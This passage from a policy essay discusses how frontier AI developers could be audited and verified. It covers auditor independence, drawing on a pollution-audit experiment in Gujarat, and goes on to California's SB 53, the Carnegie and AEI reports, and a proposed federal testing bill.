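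A bigger problem is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, tested the effect of this arrangement on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For some of the 473 factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report that emissions were within the limit when they were above it, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

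Illinois requires auditors to have no financial conflicts but lets the developer pick them. A state agency could instead assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fee on developers, much as New York will charge developers for its new office. However, few firms know enough about frontier models, and some of those that do will already have worked for the companies they would audit.

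*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argues that companies should design their own risk management and public bodies should verify their claims. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, partly because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to last. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, which illustrates how small the pool of independent experts is. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with mandatory transparency, for much the same reason. California dropped audits from its legislation before passing SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation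 Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stronger form of verification in September 2025. Under their bill, the Energy Department would test advanced models, and a developer that released one without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. This would give safety teams strong support, though a slow or badly run federal programme could delay useful models for months. According to Mondaq's July 2026 review of the field, there was still no federal law on frontier developers, and one was unlikely soon. A recent executive order had instead set up a voluntary scheme, under which the director of the National Security Agency determines which models are covered.
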